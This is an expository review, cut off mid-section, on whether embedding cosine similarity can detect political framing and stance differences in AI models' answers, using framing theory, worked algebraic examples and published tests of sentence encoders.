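# Can embedding similarity detect differences in political framing between AI models' answers?

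## What framing, stance and embedding similarity are

Framing an issue means choosing which parts of it to present and how much prominence to give each. Scholars of politics and the media have studied framing in newspapers, speeches and survey questions for decades. More recently, researchers have studied it in the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models may both decline to take a side on immigration, while one writes mostly about crime at the border and the other mostly about farms that cannot find workers.

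Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers compare them by computer. One common method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in a space with many dimensions. It then measures how close the embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. A high score is evidence that two models gave politically equivalent answers only if the score responds to framing as well as to a shared topic, such as immigration.

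### Framing

Most work on framing starts from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) described framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. His example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it highlighted certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and commended American support for the other side. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in a text may include none.

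Entman used "salient" to mean noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers can make a point more salient by where they place it, by repeating it, or by tying it to symbols their readers already know. They also frame by leaving things out, and Entman thought omissions might matter as much as inclusions, since readers who never see a rival explanation can hardly weigh it. This makes framing harder to measure from texts, because the omitted material isn't there to analyze.

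The best-known evidence that framing affects people is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble. When they said that 400 people would die under it, only 22 percent did, although the two descriptions are logically identical. Political framing more often works by emphasising one consideration over another. In a survey experiment that Entman also cites, a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Researchers call this emphasis framing, and *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news coverage,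 treats it as central to the field.

### Topic, stance and emphasis

Four invented answers to one question, "Should the city raise the minimum wage?", make it easier to keep framing apart from its neighbours.

| | Answer | Stance | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes. The city should raise the minimum wage, because that is only fair to the people who work in its shops. | For | Fairness to workers |
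| B | Yes. Better-paid staff stay longer and get more done, so a higher wage floor would make local firms more productive. | For | Business productivity |
| C | No. The city should not raise the minimum wage, because that is only fair to the people who own its shops. | Against | Fairness to owners |
| D | Opinions differ. A higher minimum wage would help many low-paid workers pay their rent. It could raise prices in shops and restaurants, lead small firms to cut hours or hire fewer young people, and add to what the city pays its staff. | Neutral | Mostly costs |

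All four have the same topic, which is what a text is about. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (Field et al., 2018) distinguishes agenda-setting, the choice of which topics to cover, from framing, the choice of which attributes of a topic to highlight.

Stance is whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a stated target. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), which draws on 227 papers to sort out how language researchers use such terms, says the target can be a person, a policy, an event or a claim. Here the target is raising the minimum wage. Stance differs from tone. In one of the paper's examples, a writer who sides with gun owners warns that a firearm ban "will only cause deaths of innocent citizens". The language is negative throughout, but counting negative words would do little to identify which side the writer is on. Entman had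 a related complaint about human coders, who often tally positive and negative statements as if each had the same influence on readers.

Emphasis is how much space and prominence a text gives each consideration, whatever its stance. D takes no side, but 28 of its 42 words are about costs. Emphasis is one of the main tools of framing, but not the only one. A writer can list a policy's costs at length to rebut each one, and the word count would then wrongly suggest that the text presents the policy as costly.

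The example also shows why stance cannot be used as a proxy for framing. A and B agree about what the city should do but give almost entirely different reasons. Someone persuaded by A might well want the increase even if it didn't make firms more productive, while B gives no reason to support it in that case.

Balanced answers show the difference more clearly, and they matter in practice because a model may decline to take sides on contested questions. Suppose a second model reversed D's proportions, with 28 words on what workers gain and 14 on costs, a third kept the proportions but left out the effect on young people's jobs, and a fourth replaced "minimum wage" with "wage mandate". All of these answers would be neutral, but they would differ from D in emphasis, omission and word choice respectively. Word choice can frame an issue, and Field and colleagues mention "death tax" and "estate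 tax", two American names for the same tax, as frames that come as stock phrases. Entman argues that a reporter can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge the story's overall frame. Balance in his sense would mean making two or more interpretations equally easy for an inattentive reader to pick up.

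### Dimensions of an issue, and frames that carry a viewpoint

Researchers use "frame" to mean either a dimension of an issue or a particular view of it, and this causes much of the confusion about measurement. The standard procedure comes from the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007). As *Paired Completion* (Angus and O'Neill, 2024) summarises it, the researcher picks an issue, lists its dimensions, writes out the framings people give each dimension, and then labels texts by hand. For climate change, "causes" is a dimension, and "human emissions are responsible" is a framing of it. People on any side can discuss causes, but a writer who uses that framing is committed to a view of how things stand. Angus and O'Neill think that Entman, as well as Chong and Druckman, had this fuller sense in mind, which is close to a world-view.

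Much computational work nevertheless labels dimensions and calls them frames. The most widely used list, from the *Policy Frames Codebook* by Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2020), has 15 categories, including "Other", meant to fit any policy issue. Economics covers costs, benefits and other financial implications, including wages and employment. Fairness and Equality covers how laws, rewards and resources are applied or distributed among people, and how the interests of different groups are balanced. Such categories are called issue-generic, as opposed to issue-specific frames, which make sense only for one issue. Researchers can use generic categories to compare coverage of guns with coverage of immigration. The categories don't show which side the writer is on, so Boydstun and colleagues have their coders record tone (pro, anti or neutral) separately.

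Under that scheme, an answer's primary frame is the one that comes across most strongly, which is often but not always the one the writer uses most. A and C would share a primary frame, Fairness and Equality, though they want opposite things and disagree about whom the city should be fair to. B and D would both have Economics as their primary frame. The categories can overlap, so all four answers would probably receive at least one Economics code, because the definition of Economics includes wages.

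Roy and Goldwasser (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media*, show that passages in the same broad category can still frame an issue differently. They quote two passages on immigration. A left-wing site describes undocumented immigrants who work seven days a week for less than the minimum wage, and a right-wing site blames mass immigration for the stagnant wages of American workers. Both passages use the economic frame, and both could be true, but the first invites concern about the immigrants' wages and the second about those of American workers.

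To see whether this was typical, Roy and Goldwasser collected 21,645 articles on abortion, immigration and gun control from outlets with a known left or right bias. They ranked the single words that signal each broad frame by their importance in left-wing and in right-wing articles, and compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 depending on the topic, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they used two- and three-word phrases instead, such as "minimum wage" and "stagnant wages", the correlation dropped to between 0.25 and 0.40. Phrases are rarer than single words, so their rankings are noisier, which may explain some of the drop. But the phrases were also better at predicting whether an article came from the left or the right, on all three topics. The two sides therefore seem to share broad frames to a large extent but differ in the more specific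 framing within them.

Daffara and two colleagues reached a compatible view by comparing the concepts themselves. Each of them rated 15 concepts on four properties, such as how strongly a concept attaches to particular entities, and a clustering program grouped the concepts by their ratings. The program grouped generic media frames with topics, and stance with sentiment. Because there were only three raters, and they agreed only weakly on two of the four properties (correlations of 0.31 and 0.26), the grouping is better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement. Still, it suggests that the word "frame" can be ambiguous. A study that reports that two models "frame" the minimum wage differently may mean that one wrote more about economics, or that both wrote about economics but supported different conclusions.

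### How a text becomes an embedding

Older methods represent a text by counting its words. *From Symbols to Embeddings* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a survey for social scientists, gives the example of "Good, not bad" and "Bad, not good", which contain the same words in the same numbers, so a word count can't distinguish them. An embedding replaces the counts with numbers that a neural network learns. The network starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until it does well at some training task. People usually don't know what any single number in the list stands for, so they can't look up an entry for "fairness" or "supports" in the embedding of answer A.

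*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) describes a widely used design. The design starts with BERT, a network already trained on a large body of text, which produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or piece of a word. Sentence-BERT then averages these vectors into one embedding for the whole sentence, a step called pooling. BERT can also compare two sentences directly by processing them together, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million comparisons and about 65 hours. With one embedding per sentence, it takes about five seconds. This speed explains much of the method's appeal, but the network has to compress each text without using the text it will be compared with.

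Once two texts have embeddings *u* and *v*, each with *n* numbers, their cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With only two numbers per text the arithmetic is easy to follow. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, because the second vector is twice as long but points the same way. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0, and opposite directions give −1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the formula doesn't change.

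Averaging BERT's raw output does not by itself make a good embedding. Reimers and Gurevych tested this method on seven sets of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity or relatedness. The average rank correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and the human ratings was only 0.55, and further training raised it to 0.75.

One common form of such training is contrastive: it pulls some pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. In the triplet version, the network sees an anchor text *a*, a positive text *p* that should end up near it, and a negative text *n* that should end up further away. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *From Semantics to Style*, write the penalty as

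loss = max(0, *m* + cos(*a*, *n*) − cos(*a*, *p*))

where *m* is a margin, 0.2 by default in their experiments. If the anchor has a cosine of 0.8 with the positive and 0.7 with the negative, the loss is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and training nudges the network to widen the gap. If the negative is already down at 0.5, the loss is zero and the network leaves that triplet alone.

The people who assemble the training data choose which text is the positive, because the formula doesn't determine it. With A as the anchor, B as the positive and C as the negative, the network learns to group answers by stance. If B and C are swapped, it learns to group arguments about fairness and separate them from arguments about productivity. The people making this choice usually have a use in mind other than comparing stance or framing. For one of their models, Reimers and Gurevych used about 1.8 million triplets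 from Wikipedia, in which the positive came from the same section of an article as the anchor and the negative from another section.

Their general-purpose model learned instead from about a million sentence pairs that people had labelled according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The network had to predict the label from the two embeddings and the difference between them. This training encouraged embeddings that let a classifier recognise a contradiction, but that doesn't require contradictory sentences to be far apart.

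### What "similar" meant in the training and test data

The standard test of an embedding is semantic textual similarity, which its founders defined as "the degree of semantic equivalence between two sentences". People rate pairs of sentences, often on a scale from 0 to 5, and the tester checks whether the cosine scores put the pairs in the same order. Yamauchi and Aizawa compared 21 datasets of this general kind and note that each dataset's creators explained similarity to their raters with a short description and a few examples. In one dataset, two questions on a computer help forum match if they are functionally equivalent. Another focuses on matching conversational phrasing and slang. Some newer datasets measure relatedness, a looser standard under which "There was a lemon tree next to the house" and "The boy enjoyed reading under the lemon tree" count as highly related even though they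 state different things. By that standard, all four minimum-wage answers are highly related.

The definition of similarity closest to what a framing researcher would want comes from a collection of 6,000 pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims and give similar reasons. A and B would fail the second condition. Reimers and Gurevych tested three methods with no training on these pairs, and all did badly. Their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.43, with plain weighted word counts doing best. After training on such pairs, the smaller version of Sentence-BERT reached 0.74, but only 0.51 when tested on a topic it hadn't trained on. It had apparently learned more about how people argue over those particular topics than about what makes two reasons the same.

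Yamauchi and Aizawa tested whether these different definitions lead to different embeddings by training one small extra layer per dataset on top of existing embedding models, which they left unchanged. In their BERT-based model, layers trained on the similarity and paraphrase datasets gave scores that correlated above 0.9 with one another. Some of the layers had learned a common notion of similarity instead of their own dataset's. The argument pairs were among the hardest to learn. Retraining a whole network might separate the definitions better than training one small layer, but researchers who use an embedding model off the shelf get the common notion, which can be crude. In the paper's opening example, a change of vocabulary affects the embedding model's output more than a change in who the sentence is about, though a human reader would say that only the second alters the meaning.

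### What a usable measure must do

A measure of difference between political answers should increase as their framing becomes more different. It should show a clear difference between A and B, although both say yes, and some difference between D and its reverse, although neither takes a side. It should be close to zero when only the wording differs, as between A and "Fairness to shop workers calls for a higher minimum wage, so yes, the city should do it".

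Meeting these two demands together is harder than meeting either alone, because the amount of rewording is a poor guide to the amount of reframing. Angus and O'Neill give the example of two sentences that differ only in whether a dog will "improve" or "ruin" your life. They expect an embedding to score the pair close to 1, though hardly anyone would hold both views. "Pets help to keep you fit and healthy" clearly belongs with the first sentence, but they expect that pair to get only a middling score. They want to measure alignment instead, which they define as how likely it is that a person who expressed one text would also express the other. Among the minimum-wage answers, A and C correspond to the two dog sentences.

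Ideally, a measure would also show which way two answers differ, such as which model gives more space to costs, but a cosine score alone cannot. It is a single number for the pair and is the same whichever text comes first, so a score of 0.85 between two models' answers does not show which one leans towards employers, or whether either does. To find the direction, researchers need additional information, such as reference texts whose framing they already know.

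Rewording a statement can also reframe it. In a group of 600 people, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome, but the change in wording changed which option most people chose. "Death tax" is a rewording of "estate tax" and also an argument against the tax. A measure that ignored every difference in wording would miss both cases. Researchers who test a measure therefore have to decide beforehand which differences in wording count as framing, and reasonable people will disagree about some pairs of texts.

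## Theory: what a cosine score adds together

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings across all their dimensions and treats every dimension alike. Some dimensions may carry information about stance or framing, but many carry other information. Writing the score as a sum of parts makes it easier to see which differences between two political answers could affect it.

### A stance part and a nuisance part

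Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, derived such a sum for online deliberation, where people write down their opinions and vote on one another's. They wanted the distance between two texts to show whether the writer of one would endorse the other. They assumed that, on any topic, the information relevant to stance lies in a few of the embedding's directions. These directions form a subspace *S*, as two directions form a plane in three-dimensional space.

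The embedding *a* of a text then splits into a piece inside *S*, written *a*ₛ, and the rest, *a*ᵣ, which is at right angles to it. If both embeddings have length 1, their cosine is simply their product *a*·*b*, the top line of the cosine formula. Multiplying out the pieces gives four terms:

(*a*ₛ + *a*ᵣ)·(*b*ₛ + *b*ᵣ) = *a*ₛ·*b*ₛ + *a*ₛ·*b*ᵣ + *a*ᵣ·*b*ₛ + *a*ᵣ·*b*ᵣ

The two middle terms are zero, because the product of vectors at right angles is zero. That leaves

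cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ₛ·*b*ₛ + *a*ᵣ·*b*ᵣ

The first term comes from the stance components of the embeddings, and the second from the nuisance components, which here include topic, wording and style. Both terms have a weight of one in the cosine score, but the second will dominate if the stance components are short vectors and the nuisance components are long ones.

An anchor text *a* can be compared with a text *p* that has the same stance and a text *n* that has the opposite stance. The difference between the two scores, cos(*a*, *p*) − cos(*a*, *n*), is the sum of a stance difference and a nuisance difference. Cosine ranks *p* above *n* only if that sum is positive. When *n* shares more of the anchor's words than *p* does, the nuisance difference is negative and may outweigh the stance difference.

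In an example from Blair and colleagues, one text says that something "should be legal" and that religion has no place in politics. A near-copy changes "legal" to "illegal" and says that religion does have a place in politics. A third text agrees with the original in different words, saying that freedom requires legislation to remain secular. Under the embedding model Sentence-T5-XL, the original had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the near-copy that contradicts it and 0.82 with the text that agrees with it.

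The algebra is exact for any choice of *S*, but the assumption that stance occupies a few directions at right angles to everything else could fail. Blair and colleagues treated framing as nuisance variation, since they prompted for new framing as well as new vocabulary when generating same-stance texts. To apply the result to framing, a researcher would have to choose *S* differently and would need separate evidence that framing also occupies a small subspace. The stance and framing subspaces might overlap, because some frames commit a writer to a viewpoint.

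### A worked example

Imagine an embedding with three parts at right angles to one another, for topic, wording and stance. Let their squared lengths be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 1. These shares are invented, but they make the sum easy to follow. Reversing the stance changes the sign of the stance part, so it contributes −0.05 instead of 0.05. Using entirely unrelated words reduces the wording contribution from 0.15 to zero. With the topic fixed, there are four possible scores:

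| | Same words as the anchor | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Same stance as the anchor | 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.00 | 0.80 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Opposite stance | 0.80 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.80 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.75 |

The text that contradicts the anchor in the same words scores 0.90, and the text that agrees with it in other words scores 0.85, so the ranking is wrong. Reversing the stance lowers the score by twice the stance share, or 0.10, while changing all the words lowers it by 0.15. In general, the ranking is wrong whenever rewording lowers the score by more than twice the stance share. A paraphrase that kept a third of the wording contribution would tie with the contradiction at 0.90, and one that kept more would rank above it.

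The same table shows why cosine can look reliable on ordinary text. People who agree about an issue often use the same words for it, so a sample of real opinions may consist mostly of pairs from the top left and bottom right cells. Those pairs score 1.00 and 0.75, so cosine ranks them correctly by a clear margin. But wording accounts for 0.15 of that 0.25 gap, so cosine would rank them correctly even if the embedding held no information about stance.

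Blair and colleagues found this kind of ambiguous pattern in votes from two deliberation platforms, Polis and Remesh. They sorted the statements each participant had voted on into five bands by cosine similarity to what the participant had written. Approval was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the nearest band than in the farthest with each of the four encoders (embedding models) they tried. Cosine clearly carries some signal about agreement in such data, but the approval rates can't show which part of the sum the signal comes from. Blair and colleagues write that cosine may succeed "for the wrong reason". Testing this requires texts in which wording and stance point in opposite directions. When they wrote such texts, accuracy fell sharply.

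### One changed sentence in a long answer

Chatbot answers are usually several sentences long, and two answers may differ politically in only one sentence. Suppose an encoder gives each of ten sentences a vector of length 1 and averages the vectors, and that the cosine between any two of the sentences is *c*. One sentence is then replaced with a version that has a cosine of 0.90 with the original. Assume the new sentence is as similar to the other nine as the old one was.

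The cosine is the same for sums as for averages. The squared length of each sum is 10 + 90*c*, which comes from ten vectors multiplied by themselves and 90 products between different sentences. The product of the old sum with the new one is almost identical, except that one of the ten 1s has become 0.90. The cosine between the two answers is therefore

(9.9 + 90*c*) / (10 + 90*c*) = 1 − 0.1 / (10 + 90*c*)

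This comes to 0.9988 if the sentences are already fairly alike (*c* = 0.8) and 0.99 if they have nothing in common (*c* = 0). With *c* = 0.8, swapping the sentence for a harmless paraphrase at 0.85 would give 0.9982. The paraphrase still wrongly ranks as the bigger change, but the gap has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.0006, and a slight difference anywhere else in the two answers could hide it.

Averaging hides isolated changes much more than consistent ones. Suppose all ten sentences in an answer take the same side, each with the stance share of 0.05 from the worked example, and a second answer reverses every one. The reversals all point the same way, so they don't cancel. With *c* = 0.8 the two answers score 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 for one sentence compared with its reversal. Cosine similarity therefore separates two answers that argue opposite sides throughout more easily than it separates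 a balanced answer from a version with one loaded sentence.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved a more general result about averaging. If *k* sentence vectors have an average distance of *d* from one another (1 minus their cosine), the average cosine between the pooled vector and its own sentences is

√(1 − *d*(*k* − 1)/*k*)

The cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and any one of its sentences is 0.91 for ten sentences with *d* = 0.2, but only 0.32 for ten unrelated sentences. The more topics an answer covers, the less its embedding resembles that of any one sentence.

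Real encoders process a text as a whole, so treating its vector as an average of sentence vectors is an approximation. Gao and colleagues tested this approximation by joining ten sentences from research abstracts into one text and encoding the result directly. They did this 600 times, with sentences that were adjacent, further apart or chosen at random. The rank correlation between the sentences' diversity and their distance from the whole text was 0.88, so the encoder behaved much as the theorem predicts.

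Encoders also depart from a plain average by giving more weight to the start of a text. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) reports that the first sentence received more than an equal share of the weight even after the sentences were shuffled. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared full-text embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with embeddings of each text's parts. On one dataset, the average cosine was 0.87 with the beginning, 0.75 with the middle and 0.73 with the end. A reversed opening sentence would presumably lower the score by more than the calculation above suggests, and a reversed closing sentence by less. This bias might help a little with detecting framing, because placement is one way to make a point salient and a plain average ignores sentence order.

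A small change within one long sentence can also have little effect on the cosine. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence about grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine under the SONAR encoder was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the worked example.

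Text length alone can change a cosine score. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 comments from two political forums on Reddit to several lengths. As the comments went from 10 words to 150, their average pairwise cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under the encoder DeBERTa-v3 and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, but barely changed under all-mpnet-base-v2. With some encoders, two models that write long answers will therefore look more alike than two that write short ones. Gao and colleagues think that mixing content matters more than length itself. In the abstracts they tested, joining each sentence to random others drew the embeddings together about three times as much as repeating the sentence did.

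### One number for many differences

A low score alone shows that two texts differ, but not how. In the worked example, the score is 0.90 if the second text reverses the stance, if it keeps the stance but loses two thirds of the shared wording (0.80 + 0.05 + 0.05), or if it keeps both but drifts slightly off topic (0.70 + 0.15 + 0.05).

The sum behind a cosine score can be divided in many ways, so examining its parts does not settle the matter. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) shows this with the words "ultraviolet" and "light", whose cosine was 0.485. With axes chosen to be statistically independent, a single axis, interpretable as "spectrum", contributed 0.296 of the total. After the axes were rotated, none stood out, but the total was still 0.485. An analyst can look for axes that make sense to people, but that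 requires the embeddings themselves and a method beyond computing the score.

A cosine score is also harder to trace back to particular words than an ordinary classifier's output. Cosine multiplies the two embeddings together, so the contribution of a word in one answer depends on the other answer. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) concludes that rating the importance of single features is therefore not enough, and describes methods that attribute the similarity to pairs of features, one from each text.

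The sign of the score also doesn't separate agreement from disagreement. In the worked example, two texts on the same topic would score at least 0.60, not near −1, even if both the wording and stance parts were fully reversed, because the topic part keeps the total high. A neutral answer halfway between the two sides would have the same cosine with a supportive answer as with an opposed one if those two answers used the same wording.

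### Why the values depend on the model

The shares of topic, wording and stance, which the example has so far treated as fixed, depend on how the encoder was trained. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that in some models these shares are arbitrary. They studied a simple kind of recommender system that gives each user and each item a vector and makes predictions from the products of user and item vectors.

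For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first entry of every item vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3, the 3s cancel in each product, so every prediction stays the same. But the two item vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Training that rewards only good predictions does not favour either version.

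This freedom depends on the regularization used, a penalty during training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One allows the rescaling, and in an extreme case every item can have a cosine of zero with every other item. The other leads to a single set of cosines, although they leave open whether those are the best measure of similarity. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, which combine several kinds of regularization, but didn't demonstrate this.

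Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the fault lies in the training, not in cosine. If training keeps every vector at length 1, stretching an axis would break that rule, so the arbitrary choice disappears. Much contrastive training does this, including the training of many sentence encoders. Bouhsine concedes that the critique holds for recommender systems trained on plain dot products, and for any model whose vectors are rescaled to length 1 only after training. The reply seems right, so the critique isn't a reason to dismiss modern sentence encoders as meaningless. But the reply shows only that training determines the cosines, and stance or framing may still contribute very little to them.

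Even among well-trained encoders, the same cosine can correspond to quite different degrees of similarity. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six popular encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. The share of pairs that scored at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5 to 84.5 percent across encoders. The encoders ranked the pairs much more consistently, and all six had rank correlations with the human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86.

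Baselines for unrelated texts vary even more. In Liu and Shu's Reddit data, randomly paired comments had an average cosine of 0.924 under DeBERTa-v3, 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under all-mpnet-base-v2. DeBERTa-v3 is an extreme case because it wasn't trained to compare sentences. Liu and Shu also split the average cosine exactly into contributions from different directions of the embedding space, and a single direction supplied at least 94 percent of it under all three encoders. Much of a high score may therefore come from something that nearly all texts in a collection share. A cosine of 0.92 between two models' answers means little without the name of the encoder and its score for unrelated answers.

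Tacheny's remedy is to fit a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines into human similarity ratings. This reduced the average gap between encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to under 0.08. The converted values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions, so the scale applies to only one notion of similarity. More importantly for stance, the curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. If an encoder scores a contradiction at 0.90 and a paraphrase at 0.85, the contradiction can't score below the paraphrase after conversion.

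Replacing cosine with another formula doesn't solve the problem either. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 formulas on 19 encoders. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with reference labels by an average of 0.001 on the ten encoders that spread their variance fairly evenly across dimensions, and by 0.055 on the nine where a few dimensions dominate. The tests covered general similarity, paraphrase and inference, not political stance, but they give little reason to expect another formula to recover much that cosine misses in a typical sentence encoder.

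### When framing can change the score

Cosine can still respond to framing that changes what an answer talks about. Suppose the embeddings of sentences about the costs of a minimum wage and sentences about its benefits share 0.80 of their squared length, and the remaining parts are at right angles to each other. An answer entirely about costs and one entirely about benefits would then score 0.80. An encoder should likewise distinguish an answer about border crime from one about farm labor shortages, since the two share little beyond the subject of immigration.

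Differences of emphasis are harder to detect. In the minimum-wage example, two thirds of the words in answer D were about costs and one third about benefits. If the encoder weights each side by its share of the words, the dot product of D and an answer with those proportions reversed is 0.80 + 0.20 × (2/9 + 2/9), or 0.889. Each answer's squared length is 0.80 + 0.20 × (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.911, so their cosine is 0.889/0.911, about 0.976. Reversing the emphasis therefore lowers the cosine by only about 0.024, far less than a complete rewording with no change of emphasis lowered it in the worked example.

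Cosine similarity is worst at detecting reframing that keeps nearly the same words. Answer A appeals to fairness for the people who work in the shops and answer C to fairness for the people who own them, but the two answers differ in only a few words. Switching from "estate tax" to "death tax" does change the wording part of the score, but the score doesn't distinguish a loaded synonym from a neutral one.

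Averaging over many pairs can reveal differences too small to see in one. Suppose wording makes individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, while framing shifts them by 0.01. With about 200 independent pairs in each group, the shift would be twice its standard error. Liu and Shu found a similarly small difference between left-wing and right-wing users of one forum. Comparing only comments of similar length, they added the two camps' average within-camp cosines and subtracted twice the average cosine between camps. The result fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 by 2022. In a control that preserved only each camp's mix of comment lengths, it stayed below 0.001. The embeddings picked up some difference between the camps, but it could have been one of topic, vocabulary, framing or stance.

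However, averaging removes only the nuisance variation that differs from pair to pair. This is a particular problem when the writers are AI models. If one model habitually writes short paragraphs and another writes long, hedged ones, that difference is present in every pair, and collecting more answers only measures it more precisely. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Medium Is Not the Message* that a text's source or language can bias similarity scores in this way. Before attributing a gap between two models to framing, a researcher would have to match their answers for length and style, or estimate how large a gap those habits produce when the framing is the same.

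## Controlled tests: same words, opposite stance

From the worked example, we would expect cosine similarity to wrongly rank a text that contradicts an anchor in the same words above one that agrees with it in different words. Several research groups have tested existing encoders, without retraining them, on texts like these. The encoders mostly did poorly, but how poorly depended heavily on the test's design.

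### Hard triplets

Blair and colleagues took people's opinions from 11 online deliberation datasets, on subjects including abortion, Brexit and Seattle's minimum wage, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each one twice. One rewrite reversed the stance but kept nearly all the wording, while the other kept the stance and the values behind it but changed the vocabulary, framing and sentence structure. They call the original and its two rewrites a hard triplet. An encoder gets a triplet right if the original has a higher cosine similarity with the rewrite that agrees with it than with the one that contradicts it, so guessing would score 50 percent.

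For comparison, they also tested the encoders on ordinary triplets, each made up of a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one the participant rated lower.

| Encoder | Correct on ordinary triplets | Correct on 875 hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

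Sentence-T5-XL did about as well as guessing on the hard triplets. The other three models did much worse than guessing because they usually gave the contradiction the higher score. BGE-large did this about 94 percent of the time.

Cosine similarity carries some signal about agreement in ordinary text, as the approval rates on Polis and Remesh showed. Blair and colleagues conclude from the hard triplets that this signal comes "almost entirely" from nuisance features, such as wording, that happen to correlate with people's preferences, which seems too strong. In the worked example, stance supplied 0.10 of the 0.25 gap between ordinary pairs, yet the encoder would have failed every hard triplet. A failure shows that the difference in wording outweighed the difference in stance, but the embedding may still hold a good deal of information about stance. Blair and colleagues' own later experiments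 suggest that it does, because a simple projection fitted to participants' votes recovered preferences from the unchanged embeddings.

The percentages also depend on the instructions to GPT-4o, which was told to maximise the shared words in one rewrite and minimise them in the other. Two chatbots answering the same question independently will rarely produce near-copies with opposite conclusions. The hard triplets are therefore good evidence of what cosine similarity responds to most strongly, but they don't show how often it would err in an audit of chatbot answers.

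### Holding the wording constant

A fairer test of whether an encoder detects stance would compare agreements and contradictions that share equally many words with the original. Frias (2026) ran such a comparison in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, as part of an audit of software that uses a cosine cutoff to decide, for example, whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. In one case, an encoder gave a cosine of 0.96 to two clinical trial instructions, one to withhold the study drug from certain patients and the other to administer it, and the software accepted the change.

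Frias argues that reversals and agreements naturally differ in how much of the original wording they keep. A writer can reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but restating it in new words means replacing most of it. In Frias's texts, the words shared with the original made up about 72 percent of all distinct words in the two texts for a natural reversal, and about 6 percent for a full restatement. Comparing collected examples of each therefore mixes up the effect of stance with the effect of wording.

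Frias built four variants of each of 20 short texts to separate the two. Two variants agreed with the original and two contradicted it. In each pair, one variant shared many words with the original and the other shared few. Frias used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen agreement has a higher cosine similarity to its original than a randomly chosen contradiction. AUROC is 1 if every agreement ranks above every contradiction, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 if every contradiction ranks above every agreement.

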